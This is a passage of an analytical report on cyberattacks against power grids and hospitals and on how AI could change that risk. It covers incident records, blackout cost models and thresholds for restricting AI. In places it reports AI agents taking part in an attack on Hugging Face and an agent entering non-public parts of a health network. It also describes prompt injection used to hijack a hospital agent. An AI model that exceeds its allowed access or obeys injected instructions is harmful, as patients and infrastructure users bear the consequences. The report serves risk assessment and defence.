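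At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to destroy data across the internal network, but security software blocked them. A senior minister said afterwards that Poland had come "very close" to a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That claim is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's analysis of the wind and solar farms. The minister may have meant the large plant, but it isn't clear whether that plant could have kept running if the attackers had destroyed its data.

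CERT Polska did not reveal the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, until August 2026. The intruders had been studying the plant's network since 18 December. On 29 December they stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and the water treatment system, and set passwords to keep the operators out. Staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30 a.m., roughly two hours after that day's intrusion began, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the equipment and loaded backup copies of its programs. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

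Researchers disagreed about who was responsible. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group. The Record reports a formal attribution to the FSB in July 2026, though CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

The campaign against exposed controllers in the United States is harder to assess. The FBI and its partner agencies attribute it to a group affiliated with Iran and believe the group wants to cause disruption in the United States. The victims include local governments, water systems and energy companies. In a few cases the attacks disrupted operations and cost money, but the agencies have not published how many customers lost a service, for how long, or whether any of them were electricity customers.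 In one small case, the attackers left a controller's normal program working but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping equipment within safe limits. An attack of this kind could damage machinery, which takes far longer to repair than an opened breaker takes to close.

The British case has the longest interruption in the table, a reported four days, but apparently had no effect on customers. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". The four-day figure and the link to Iran come from the Telegraph's unnamed sources. According to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*, a government source described the site as "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and said it was far too small to have a legal duty to report cyber incidents. The national cyber security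 centre received no reports of power cuts, according to LBC's *Iranian cyber attack on power plant was "warning shot"*.

### Why the outages were short

In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers opened breakers remotely but did not destroy the equipment that carries power, so staff could close the breakers by hand at the substations. The smaller Polish plant also had people on site who knew the process and had working backups. The wind and solar farms didn't need a quick response because their turbines and panels kept running without instructions from the grid company.

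Security software stopped the attack on the large Polish plant. Grids also have protection relays, which detect a fault and disconnect the affected section before the fault damages equipment or spreads. Past attacks give some support to the view that such safeguards keep cyberattacks small, but recent attackers have targeted the safeguards themselves, disabling relays in two of the Polish cases and alarms and shutdown functions in the US. No large equipment failure is publicly known to have followed, but it would be optimistic to assume that the remaining safeguards would always have prevented one.

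Kosmo notes that physical sabotage of Berlin's power infrastructure in January 2026 caused an outage that lasted for days, longer than any known to have been caused by a cyberattack. Restoring a controller can take only hours if a backup exists, but damaged cables and transformers need replacement parts and people who can install them.

Recovery by hand also depends on how many sites need attention at once. Suppose a grid company has ten repair crews and each can restore two sites a day. They would need a day and a half to restore 30 sites and 15 days to restore 300. An AI system that made it easy to attack ten times as many sites could therefore lengthen an outage without doing more damage at each one. The example overstates the effect on customers, because their power could return before every site was working again, but the number of trained staff does limit how quickly a grid can recover.

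AI might also help attackers overcome some failures that have limited past attacks. CERT Polska found that part of the destruction in Poland was automated and stopped within a section of a network when one attempt failed. At the smaller plant, some attempts to reach equipment failed, most likely because the attackers' reconnaissance was incomplete. An AI agent could try something else after such a failure, but its repeated attempts would give defenders more activity to notice.

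### What the North American record can show

On 2 December 2025, the chief executive of the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) told Congress that no interruption of power supply to customers in North America could be attributed to a cyberattack (Ball, 2025, *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*). E-ISAC collects and shares security information for the North American electricity industry. Its parent organisation, NERC, oversees a power system that serves nearly 400 million people.

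Ball's testimony is probably still true, but it predates the controller campaign that began by March 2026, whose targets included energy companies. When McDonnell interviewed Fitzsimmons in March, the US had still avoided a large-scale breach of the grid. That is a weaker claim than Ball's, because it doesn't rule out smaller breaches. The FBI advisory mentions disruption but not whether any electricity customer lost power. No publicly known case contradicts Ball's testimony, though that isn't official confirmation that it holds for 2026.

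The attack on the smaller Polish plant could have gone unattributed. Maintenance was under way when the turbine stopped, and the company at first blamed a contractor's mistake. It reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and the analysis took more than three months. The operators' recovery work had erased some of the evidence, and the attackers had erased more. The Record reports that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its logs through a reset.

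A similar event at an American plant on an ordinary day could easily be recorded as a technical fault. A blackout affecting millions of people would attract much more scrutiny. The North American record is therefore good evidence that no cyberattack has caused a large blackout there, but weaker evidence that none has caused a small one.

US officials also worry that intruders are already inside infrastructure networks, waiting to act. According to Ball, the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon has been active since mid-2021 and focuses on keeping access to critical infrastructure for possible later disruption, rather than on stealing data quickly. Fitzsimmons thought it likely that hackers had already entered the IT networks of critical infrastructure, ready to use that access "for a time and place of their choosing." The acting head of CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency,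 has called major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

These officials deserve to be taken seriously because they see classified information, but they also have reasons to emphasise the danger. Ball, for example, used his testimony to ask Congress to fund programmes in which E-ISAC takes part. He also told the committee that E-ISAC knew of no specific, credible and imminent threat to the grid. The warning therefore concerns a capability rather than a known plan, though intruders could still be inside grid systems, waiting to act.

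A few more quiet years won't show whether defences are strong or capable attackers are holding back, because the record would look the same either way. Details of how far evicted intruders had got would be more informative. Fitzsimmons was talking about IT networks, and an intruder who has only reached the office network still has the hardest part of the work ahead. If investigators regularly found intruders with tested control over breakers, restraint would be the better explanation. Utilities could also hire teams to attack their working networks under supervision and publish the combined results. If those teams often reached the controls, it would be hard to credit the defences for the quiet record.

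Attacks by those with less reason to hold back suggest that a long outage is difficult to cause, even for people who want one. Russia was at war with Ukraine in 2022 and caused outages mainly with missiles. The attackers in Poland wanted destruction, but no customer lost power. The Iranian-affiliated group wanted to disrupt American infrastructure during open hostilities and has caused no publicly known blackout. They are weaker evidence about Volt Typhoon, which has had years to prepare, whereas the Iranian-affiliated group seems to have attacked whatever equipment it found exposed. Ball says that nation states can disrupt critical infrastructure in North America. If he is right, restraint must explain at least part of the record of past attacks.

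AI's effect on the risk depends partly on whether restraint or engineering better explains this record. China may be holding back because an attack on the American grid could start a war, but a criminal group or an AI agent acting without instructions might not have that reason to hold back. If restraint explains much of the record, AI that gives more people the skills of a state could raise the risk even if utilities' defences stayed as good as they are now. If engineering explains most of it, those people would still face the same separated networks, protection relays and repair crews. The evidence from Poland and Ukraine supports engineering as the reason outages have been short, but it is much less clear that engineering is why the most capable states haven't tried to cause one in North America.

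## What a catastrophic blackout would take

No known cyberattack has kept a large population without power for longer than about six hours. GovAI's scenario of $100 billion in damage is far larger, with around 100 million people losing power for roughly a week. Van der Merwe started with the damage figure, estimated the blackout it would require, and then examined what attackers would need to cause one.

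The resulting average of $143 per person-day looks reasonable for the United States. The US economy produces roughly $240 per person per day, so $143 is about 60% of what an affected person would normally produce in a day. Some work continues without electricity, and people catch up on some of the rest later, but spoiled food and damaged machinery add to the cost.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine was far smaller. It caused roughly 70,000 person-days without power, which would have cost about $10 million at the same rate. The actual cost was probably lower because Ukrainian incomes are much lower than American ones.

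### Why a long blackout costs more per day

The $143 average is the same for every day of the blackout, but later days would probably cost more. On the first day, backup generators have fuel, phone masts have batteries and water tanks are full. After several days many of these run out, and one shortage makes another worse. Petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, for example, so diesel becomes harder to get just as more generators need it. A firm that loses one day's work can often make it up with overtime, but a lost week is much harder to recover.

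Suppose, for illustration, that a blackout costs $50 per person on the first day and that this daily cost rises by $31 each day after that. The average over a week is then $143 a day, as in GovAI's scenario, but the first three days account for only about a quarter of the total. Restoring power to 100 million people after three days would reduce the cost from $100 billion to about $24 billion. If the daily cost were a flat $143 per person, the three days would still cost $43 billion.

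The real pattern could be less steep. Some costs come all at once, such as a ruined batch in a factory or spoiled food in a freezer. In a very long blackout, the daily cost might also level off as people leave the area and portable generators arrive.

The available estimates don't settle the question. Knake's figures for the 2003 blackout imply $20 to $50 per person-day. Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group estimate that an attack affecting 100,000 customers would cost nearly $39 million a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. That is nearly $390 a day per customer, or roughly $165 per person if each account serves the US average number of people. This is already above GovAI's average, and it isn't clear that Dragos and Brattle were estimating the cost of a long outage. Inflation explains some of the difference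 from 2003, but probably not most of it.

### Two ways to keep the power off

GovAI examined two ways to cause a blackout on this scale. In the first, attackers physically damage critical grid equipment. The power then stays off until someone repairs, replaces or bypasses the equipment. Large transformers are the main worry because they can take years to replace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

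Estimates of how much damage would cause a catastrophic blackout vary a lot. Knake's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations mentions a scenario in which disrupting just nine transformers could cause widespread outages. Even if that is right, it mainly describes how a blackout could start. Operators would still have all their other transformers and could use them to restore much of the system. Keeping 100 million people without power for a week would probably require damage in many more places.

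The second way is to trigger a cascading failure and then sustain it. Attackers would not need to destroy anything, but most of the grid would then remain intact. Once the black-start plants are running, operators can reconnect customers in small blocks and join the restored areas together. To prevent this, attackers would have to keep interfering for days while engineers looked for them, cut off remote connections and switched equipment by hand. Johansmeyer (2025) notes that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, and the outages in Ukraine fit that description.

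Restoration time therefore limits the damage. Suppose 100 million people lose power, and each day operators reconnect half of those still waiting. The blackout would total 200 million person-days and cost about $29 billion at $143 per person-day, or less if the early days are cheaper. A blackout of 700 million person-days would have to last much longer. For example, if power came back at a steady rate, the last customers would wait two weeks.

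Operators can also try to limit how far a blackout spreads. Johns Hopkins APL's *Weathering the Storm* (2026) considers how to split the grid into separate islands during an emergency, starting with the areas that balancing authorities already manage. Operators would have to cut off some customers in islands with too little generation, but a region that separates in time might avoid a complete collapse.

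Much of this depends on people who can work without the computers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier to attackers and a source of resilience after an attack. It warns that using AI in more critical systems could weaken this protection. A utility that replaces experienced operators with software might save money in an ordinary year but take longer to recover from an attack.

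### Why coordination is the main obstacle

GovAI found no single missing technical skill that AI could supply to make the whole attack possible. Attackers appear to be limited mainly by their capacity to coordinate different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

The American grid has many separate targets. It is made up of three independent grids with more than 7,000 power plants, according to *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Another CSIS paper, *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, notes that thousands of utilities operate on these grids, with different budgets, IT support and security standards. CSIS says these differences make it difficult for defenders to take a uniform approach to security. But they also make a large attack harder, since what works at one utility may fail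 at the next.

Attackers would also have to stay hidden everywhere until they were ready. If, for example, they needed access to 100 sites for six months, and each site had an independent 1% chance per month of discovering them, they would have only about a one in 400 chance of going unnoticed. One discovery needn't ruin the plan, but it could lead investigators to search other utilities for the same signs.

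The chance of a catastrophic blackout depends heavily on how many of the attacks have to succeed. In 2015, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and the University of Cambridge modelled an attack on power generators in the eastern US. Knake says their scenario needed only 10% of the targeted generators to go offline. If attackers targeted 100 generators and had an independent 15% chance of taking down each one, they would take down at least ten about 94% of the time. If they needed 30, their chance would be well below one in a thousand. So two analysts who agree on how skilled the attackers are could reach opposite conclusions about the risk if they disagree on how many generators have to fail.

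The constraint is weakest where one cloud service controls many batteries or solar farms. This seems like the best objection to GovAI's conclusion, though small sites that share a cloud service are very different from 100 large power plants. CSIS reports that the US grid also gains about 60 vulnerable points a day, by NERC's estimate, and Fitzsimmons told McDonnell that expanding the grid to meet AI's demand for power gives adversaries more to attack. More entry points make it easier to break into some utility, but they help an attacker much less in controlling many utilities at once.

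### Other estimates

The table compares GovAI's scenario with the 2003 blackout and three modelled attacks. The last column gives the damage per person affected, regardless of the length of the outage. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Blackout | People without power | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US, 2003 (actual, no attack) | 50 million | $4–10 billion | $80–200 |
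| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | $100 billion | $1,000 |
| Lloyd's and Cambridge scenario | 93 million | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | $2,600 to over $10,800 |
| Attack on Texas batteries | 30 million | $12–65 billion | $400–2,200 |
| Attack on UK batteries | 67 million | $2.7–13.5 billion | $40–200 |

The Lloyd's and Cambridge scenario, as Insurance Journal describes it, blacks out 15 states and Washington, D.C., disrupts water supplies and transport, and could lead to more than $70 billion in insurance claims. It affects slightly fewer people than GovAI's scenario but costs between two and a half and ten times as much. At $143 per person-day, the lower cost estimate would require everyone affected to lose power for 18 days, and the upper one for about 75. The upper estimate equals more than six weeks of what those people normally produce, even at today's incomes, and is best read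 as an extreme case with a very slow recovery. Lloyd's members sell insurance, so they benefit when companies worry about such events, although they would also have to pay the claims.

The estimates for batteries come from Centrii, a security firm that helps energy companies assess this kind of risk. Its August 2026 report, *Gridlock*, models attacks that make grid batteries charge or discharge together, or respond too slowly, until the grid loses its balance. Centrii ran 10,000 simulations for three levels of security, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). It estimates that compromising about 1,500 units, or 5.4% of the battery fleet, could be enough to destabilise the Texas grid, and that compromising around 400 units, or 29% of national capacity, could be enough to black out the whole UK.

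The damage estimates are hard to reconcile, because damage per person is about ten times higher in Texas than in the UK. At GovAI's average cost per day of outage, the British figures correspond to an outage of between seven hours and a day and a half, and the Texan ones to between three and 15 days. Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, says that the attack damages no batteries, so something other than broken batteries would have to keep Texas dark for that long. A difficult restart could explain a few days, but 15 seems high. The Texan figures would imply a shorter outage if each day cost far more than GovAI assumes.

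Centrii also puts the chance of a major cyberattack on battery systems in the next five years at 92%. That is hard to reconcile with the record so far, in which an attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms cut off no customers. Centrii's case for spending more on security also depends on the probability. Bringing the Texas fleet up to a recognised standard would cost $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion, far less than the $12 billion to $65 billion in damage from a blackout. But if the real chance of such a blackout were 5%, the expected damage would be $0.6 billion to $3.3 billion, about the same as the cost of preventing it.

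Still, battery owners may spend too little on security. The owner of a 100-megawatt site would lose about $1.2 million from a month's outage, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Single 100MW BESS outage could cause a US$1.2 million monthly loss*. (Energy Central attributes the same loss to a single four-hour outage, which would require an implausibly high electricity price.) The 100,000 customers in the Dragos and Brattle example would lose that much in about 45 minutes. Dragos also has an interest here, since it sells security for industrial systems, but customers would still lose money much faster than the owner even if its damage estimate is several times too high.

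Murray and colleagues modelled much smaller attacks. In two of their nine models, a highly skilled group, one level below the most capable states, sabotages a utility by crossing from its office network into its control systems. One utility serves about 500,000 customers and the other 7 to 9 million, to allow a comparison of whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended companies. For the larger utility, they seem to assume that about a million customers lose power. At $143 per person-day, that outage would have to last a month to cause even $10 billion in damage.

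Language models role-playing as experts estimated how much AI helps in these two cases, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. Human experts made their own estimates only for a ransomware attack on a small business. Their estimates of how much AI increases the risk were much higher than the language models' estimates, in some cases over ten times as high. The utility models may therefore understate AI's effect. They also reflect the AI systems of October 2025, before any AI model had completed AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks.

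It isn't surprising that these estimates disagree. Carnegie Mellon University researchers point out that much work on grid attacks uses artificial or outdated grid models, and that studies differ in how they simulate reserves and load shedding. They also call for more plausible assumptions about attackers and more studies of grids already under stress. GovAI's estimate seems the most useful of the large ones because it starts from the damage and shows what attackers would have to achieve. But it is one scenario, and a different cost per day would change how large the blackout would have to be.

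### Could hundreds of AI agents coordinate the attack?

In July 2026, the month GovAI published its report, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. This somewhat weakens GovAI's constraint. Attacking hundreds of targets is hard partly because attackers must find enough skilled people and keep them informed of each other's progress, and the agents did some of this without a human organiser.

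But they did this against one company, and GovAI's constraint covers the range of skills needed as well as the number of targets. Copies of the same model tend to have the same gaps in knowledge, so if none of them can work with an old substation controller, adding another hundred may not help much. Attackers would also need to know power engineering and how each utility has set up its equipment, and some of that information may not be online.

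Speed may matter more than numbers. In the earlier 100-site example, cutting the preparation from six months to one would raise the attackers' chance of avoiding discovery at every site from one in 400 to about 37%. But agents that work quickly may also be easier to notice. If the monthly chance of discovery at each site rose from 1% to 5%, that 37% would fall to about 0.6%. The July incidents don't show how stealthy agents can be when told to hide, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

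The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risks, is more worried than GovAI. It argues that AI systems able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish without human help could amount to superweapons, comparable in harm to nuclear weapons and possibly easier to acquire. This seems too strong for an attack on one utility, since GovAI estimates that even a very bad outage for a million people would be far from catastrophic. The comparison is more plausible for a system that could attack hundreds of utilities at once and keep them from recovering, but no public test has measured that ability.

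### Who would be willing to do it

GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack. If so, it is unclear how better AI would change the risk from them, because outside active conflict they hold back mostly for fear of retaliation or escalation. This explanation fits the record of past attacks, but that fear may restrain a state much less in a war, when it may already be suffering the retaliation it feared.

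Fear of retaliation could also make states choose smaller attacks. The attacker in Murray and colleagues' utility models tries to stay below the level that would make retaliation certain. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because he thinks it makes no sense to use up the best offensive tools on everything at once. Once defenders have seen a tool, they can start to protect themselves against it.

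*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI might weaken deterrence by making attacks harder to trace. Today only a few states could plausibly black out 100 million people, so the victim would have a short list of suspects and might retaliate without conclusive proof. If AI gave many more groups the same ability, the list would grow and each group would have less reason to fear retaliation. The victim might also blame the wrong country, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that such confusion could increase the risk of war.

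*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) says that terrorist groups and other small non-state actors may be more willing to attack because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation. This is more convincing for terrorists than for ordinary criminals. A ransomware gang wants a payment, and it can get one without drawing as much government attention as a blackout across half the country would. Knake considered states the main threat but did not rule out criminals. A gang could also cause a larger outage than it intended, though probably not one that lasted a week.

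Better AI would also help defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that the biggest beneficiaries would be small and medium-sized organisations, which run much of critical infrastructure but lack money and expertise. This should eventually reduce the risk, but a dangerous period could come first. Attackers can use a new model as soon as it is available, while a utility may need weeks of planning before it can take a controller offline to fix it.

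An AI agent acting without instructions has no territory or population to retaliate against, and there is no good reason to think the threat of retaliation would deter it. Deterrence would have to work through the people who run the agent, and they may not know what it is doing. But the agents in the July incidents were mostly trying to do well on tests. Such an agent might cause a small outage by accident, but it would have little reason to keep fighting a national recovery effort for a week. A state losing control of an agent it had built for sabotage would be more worrying, since that agent might already have the tools and access. In the Axios article, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised the possibility of a state losing control of an AI agent.

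### Why GovAI prefers a $10 billion threshold

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed specifically at it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers cause such a blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so those risks should justify restricting it first. It isn't clear that restricting AI would do much to hinder the most capable states. The first argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone testing for those other risks and acting on the results. Otherwise, a threshold for grid attacks could be a useful backup, even if it should rarely be the first to apply.

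The report suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold, because attacks on that scale appear qualitatively easier. At $143 per person-day, $10 billion is 70 million person-days without power, such as 10 million people for a week or 35 million for two days. That is still about 1,000 times larger than the 2015 outage in Ukraine. But attackers might not have to damage equipment in many places or obstruct the recovery for a week. The 2003 blackout was a cascade that cost up to $10 billion with no attacker causing or prolonging it.

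A lower threshold could also give a developer more time to respond, because an AI system would probably become able to help with a regional blackout before a national one. But existing tests don't measure this ability well either, since "Cooling Tower" covers only one site. A range with several separately configured utilities, and defenders who try to restore power during the attack, would be much closer to what GovAI thinks matters.

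## Where hospitals are vulnerable, and what past attacks did

Interrupting care at one hospital is much easier than causing a regional blackout. An intruder may only need to get into ordinary office IT, which criminals often do. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US health care in 2025, more than on any other kind of critical infrastructure, according to *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*, a Think Global Health article by John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser. But a hospital serves far fewer people than a grid does, and nearby hospitals can usually take some of its patients. An attack would have to disrupt many hospitals at once to cause harm on a very large scale.

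### Four long-standing weaknesses

Hospitals find it hard to patch systems that are in use day and night, because updates often require a restart. IT staff wait for short planned outages and tend to put off updates that might break something. If attackers lock the records system before an update is installed, doctors lose access to patients' histories, allergies and current orders. Staff write new orders on paper, carry them to the pharmacy and laboratory, and phone for urgent results. A read-only copy of the records helps a lot. ITPro reports that 57% of buyers in the Black Book survey of European hospitals were spending on ransomware recovery, a category that includes such copies.

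Medical devices can stay in use long after their software is out of date, and a hospital often can't update them without the manufacturer. The American Hospital Association called old devices "a key vulnerability" in a letter to Congress (AHA, 2018). If a scanner fails, staff use another one or send the patient elsewhere. A stroke patient may not have time for this, because doctors need a brain scan before they choose a treatment. An infusion pump is less of a problem because nurses can usually set it at the bedside, though they may lose the automatic check against the prescription.

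A stolen staff login can be as useful to an attacker as a software flaw. In 2024, intruders got into Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims and prescriptions across the United States, through a remote-access portal that did not require a second login check, its parent company's chief executive told Congress. Attackers can also disable the login system, or a hospital may have to shut it down to get them out. Nurses then can't open records, even though the records are intact, and may be unable to log in to electronic drug cabinets. They use emergency accounts and physical keys instead.

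Many hospitals share suppliers, so one weakness can reach all of them. In July 2026, the health sector's information-sharing group warned of flaws in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. IT staff and vendors use it to manage medical devices, patient records and servers, according to H-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws in Remote Access Software* (2026). The company updated its cloud customers automatically, but nearly 2,000 copies that customers ran themselves were still exposed online. (Many of those customers are probably not hospitals.)

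The effects of a supplier's failure depend on what it supplies. If an outside laboratory fails, a hospital has to ration blood tests or send samples elsewhere. Pharmacists who lose their claims processor can't confirm that an insurer will pay, so they ask patients for the full price or hand over the medicine and hope to recover the money. Experts quoted in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) blame the hacking risk partly on industry consolidation, along with poor regulation and tight budgets.

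### AI agents inside the hospital

Hospitals have begun giving AI agents access to their own systems. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 people responsible for security and AI strategy in health care. Their answers suggest that 28% of organisations already use agents in production and another 44% are testing them. Of those surveyed, 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT. This figure probably overstates how many hospitals have unapproved agents that could affect care, because "AI tools" could include a chatbot with no access to patient records, and Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells digital security.

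An AI agent with broad access to a hospital's systems could delete information, change passwords or alter doctors' orders. An outsider could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in text it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Unlike in a ransomware attack, the hospital's systems would still appear to work. Staff notice a missing order quickly, but a plausible wrong dose might reach the patient.

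If a hospital switches off a misbehaving agent, staff would have to take back its scheduling and paperwork and check what it had already done. If the agent could have altered 2,000 medication orders and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each one, the review would take about 67 hours. Limiting each agent to one task for a set time, as Imprivata's chief medical officer suggests, would leave less to check.

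The known cases are much milder. In 2024, a meeting assistant joined a video call of hospital doctors in Ontario through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, including some who no longer worked at the hospital. Nobody had hacked anything, and care was not interrupted. In 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on spending got into non-public parts of an Australian health-programme network. The hospital sector has not yet reported an agent that shut down care.

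### A hospital outage, from the first hour

The attack on the University of New Mexico's health system on 26 October 2026 shows how quickly a hospital has to act. Administrators told staff that they had detected the breach at about 11:30 a.m., and about 40 minutes later asked them to unplug computers and turn off Wi-Fi on mobile devices, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026).

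According to UNM Health Sciences Center (2026), the health system limited the new patients it accepted from 12:30 to 2:30 p.m. It diverted ambulances to other hospitals. Staff then began restoring systems in phases, but outpatient surgery and appointments stayed suspended for the rest of the day. The clinics reopened on Tuesday, and by Wednesday everything was working again.

The two-hour diversion affected relatively few people. The system receives about 100,000 emergency visits a year, according to KSAT's *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients* (2026). That averages about 23 visits every two hours. The risk to each patient could still be high, because the hospital has the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, equipped for the most serious injuries, and no other hospital in New Mexico could fully replace it.

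The clinics probably turned away many more people. The system handles about 900,000 outpatient visits a year, or roughly 3,600 per working day, and it cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics. Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, reports "dozens" of cancelled outpatient surgeries and appointments, which seems too low unless it mainly counts surgeries.

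Officials said the attack on the New Mexico hospital hit staff computers and other end-user devices but not core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). This partly explains why the hospital recovered quickly. The attackers claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines. They later apologised and offered free decryption keys, saying they hadn't known that the devices were used to help patients. The hospital says it paid no ransom. Its quick recovery is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the attackers had locked the records and been willing to wait.

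In a longer outage, staff start paper charts in the first hours and copy what they can from backup screens. Managers cancel planned surgery the same day, because surgeons may need test results, scans and matched blood, and to free staff for emergencies. Laboratory machines may still work, but someone has to label each sample by hand and phone or carry the result back to the ward. Results that normally arrive within an hour can take much of a day.

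Some problems can persist after the wards are back to normal. University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, disconnected its systems from the internet on 22 October 2026 after detecting unusual activity on its servers. By 5 November it said its hospitals and emergency departments were fully operational. News 5 Cleveland's *UH patients face longer phone waits as cyber incident disruption continues* reported that patients still had trouble getting test results, renewing prescriptions and booking appointments online, and that one waited 20 minutes for someone to answer the phone.

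### Why the second and third days can be worse

Hospitals in the Black Book survey were far less confident about going three days without electronic records than about going one day. One likely reason is patient turnover. On the first day, staff already know most of their patients. If a fifth of inpatients go home each day and new patients replace them, about half the patients after three days will have arrived during the outage, and staff may have no history for them beyond what the patients can remember.

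Paper records also become less reliable as staff copy them. A nurse may write down a medicine list from memory, the next shift may copy it, and a doctor may then change a dose on only one of the copies. If the computers were running, the pharmacy would probably catch the difference. There are few such errors on the first day, but by the third there are more, and the staff looking for them are tired.

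Delays also become more dangerous the longer they last. A patient can often wait a day for a scan or a routine blood test, but an untreated infection or tumour gets worse. Neighbouring hospitals may also run out of free beds within days.

The first day can still be the most dangerous for some patients. Someone who has a heart attack just as the systems fail faces the greatest confusion, while by the third day the hospital may have extra staff and far fewer planned patients. Many of the hospitals in the survey also had little practice to base their answers on. ITPro reports that only a quarter had run a full simulation of working without their clinical systems in the past year. A July 2026 report, covered in *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges* (Geller, 2026), recommends that doctors and nurses train for cyberattacks as firefighters train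 for major blazes, even if they expect attacks to be rare.

Hospitals still have a backlog to clear after they restore their computers. A hospital that normally performs 40 planned operations a day and cancels them all for three days has 120 to reschedule. If it can fit in four extra operations a day, catching up takes 30 working days. Staff also have to type the paper records into the computer, and they can make mistakes as they do it.

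### The record of attacks

The table lists some of the best-known attacks on health care. They affected anything from one health system to a whole country, and the longest disruptions lasted months.

| Attack | Who was affected | What stopped, and for how long | Was AI shown to play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | About a third of NHS trusts in England | Appointments and some emergency care, for up to a week | No |
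| Ireland, May 2021 | The national health service | Most IT for weeks; full recovery took about four months | No |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Pharmacies, doctors and hospitals across the US | Claims and some prescriptions, for weeks or longer | No |
| Synnovis, June 2024 | Hospitals and GP surgeries in south-east London | Many blood tests, for months | No |
| University of Mississippi Medical Center, February 2026 | One medical centre and its 35 clinics | Clinics and planned procedures; disruption lasted weeks | No |
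| University of New Mexico, October 2026 | One health system and more than 30 clinics | Ambulances for two hours; other services for up to two days | No |

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself between computers with the same unpatched flaw. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that it led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. More than half of the affected NHS trusts were disrupted without being infected, because they had shut down systems as a precaution or lost access to ones they shared with others. A security researcher found a way to stop the spread on the evening of the attack, which probably prevented much worse disruption.

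In Ireland, the attackers handed over a decryption key within a week without receiving a ransom. Recovery still took about four months, because staff had to unlock, clean and check systems across the country. This is a reason to be cautious about the free keys offered in New Mexico, because a key removes only one obstacle to recovery.

Synnovis performs laboratory tests for several large London hospitals. After the attack on Synnovis, the hospitals stayed open, but they couldn't match blood to patients at the usual speed and relied more on type O, which most patients can safely receive. NHS England counted more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures postponed at the two worst-affected trusts. One of those trusts later named a delayed blood test as a factor in a patient's death.

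Greig (2026) reports in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* that the Mississippi attack severely limited work at the state's only children's hospital and only Level 1 trauma centre. Greig dates the attack to March, but CNN reported the clinic closures in February. The Mississippi and New Mexico attacks both hit a state's most specialised hospital. They differed mainly in how long the disruption lasted, which was weeks in one case and a few days at most in the other.

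AI agents almost certainly did not run the WannaCry or Ireland attacks, because no AI system of the time could have done so. The evidence is weaker for the 2026 attacks in Mississippi and New Mexico, because investigators have published little about them and a gang could use AI to write code without anyone finding out. In New Mexico, the attackers reportedly played a message in a synthetic voice on staff computers. Ordinary text-to-speech software can produce such a message, so it doesn't show that AI helped them break in.

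These attacks show that people can badly disrupt hospitals without AI. AI may matter more by making attacks more common. If attacks strike hospitals independently, doubling their number roughly quadruples how often two hospitals in the same city are down together. Hospitals in New Mexico and Cleveland were hit within days of each other, but they were far enough apart that both could still rely on neighbouring hospitals.

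### The race to patch

When a vendor publishes a software fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Hospitals then have to install the fix before someone builds a working attack.

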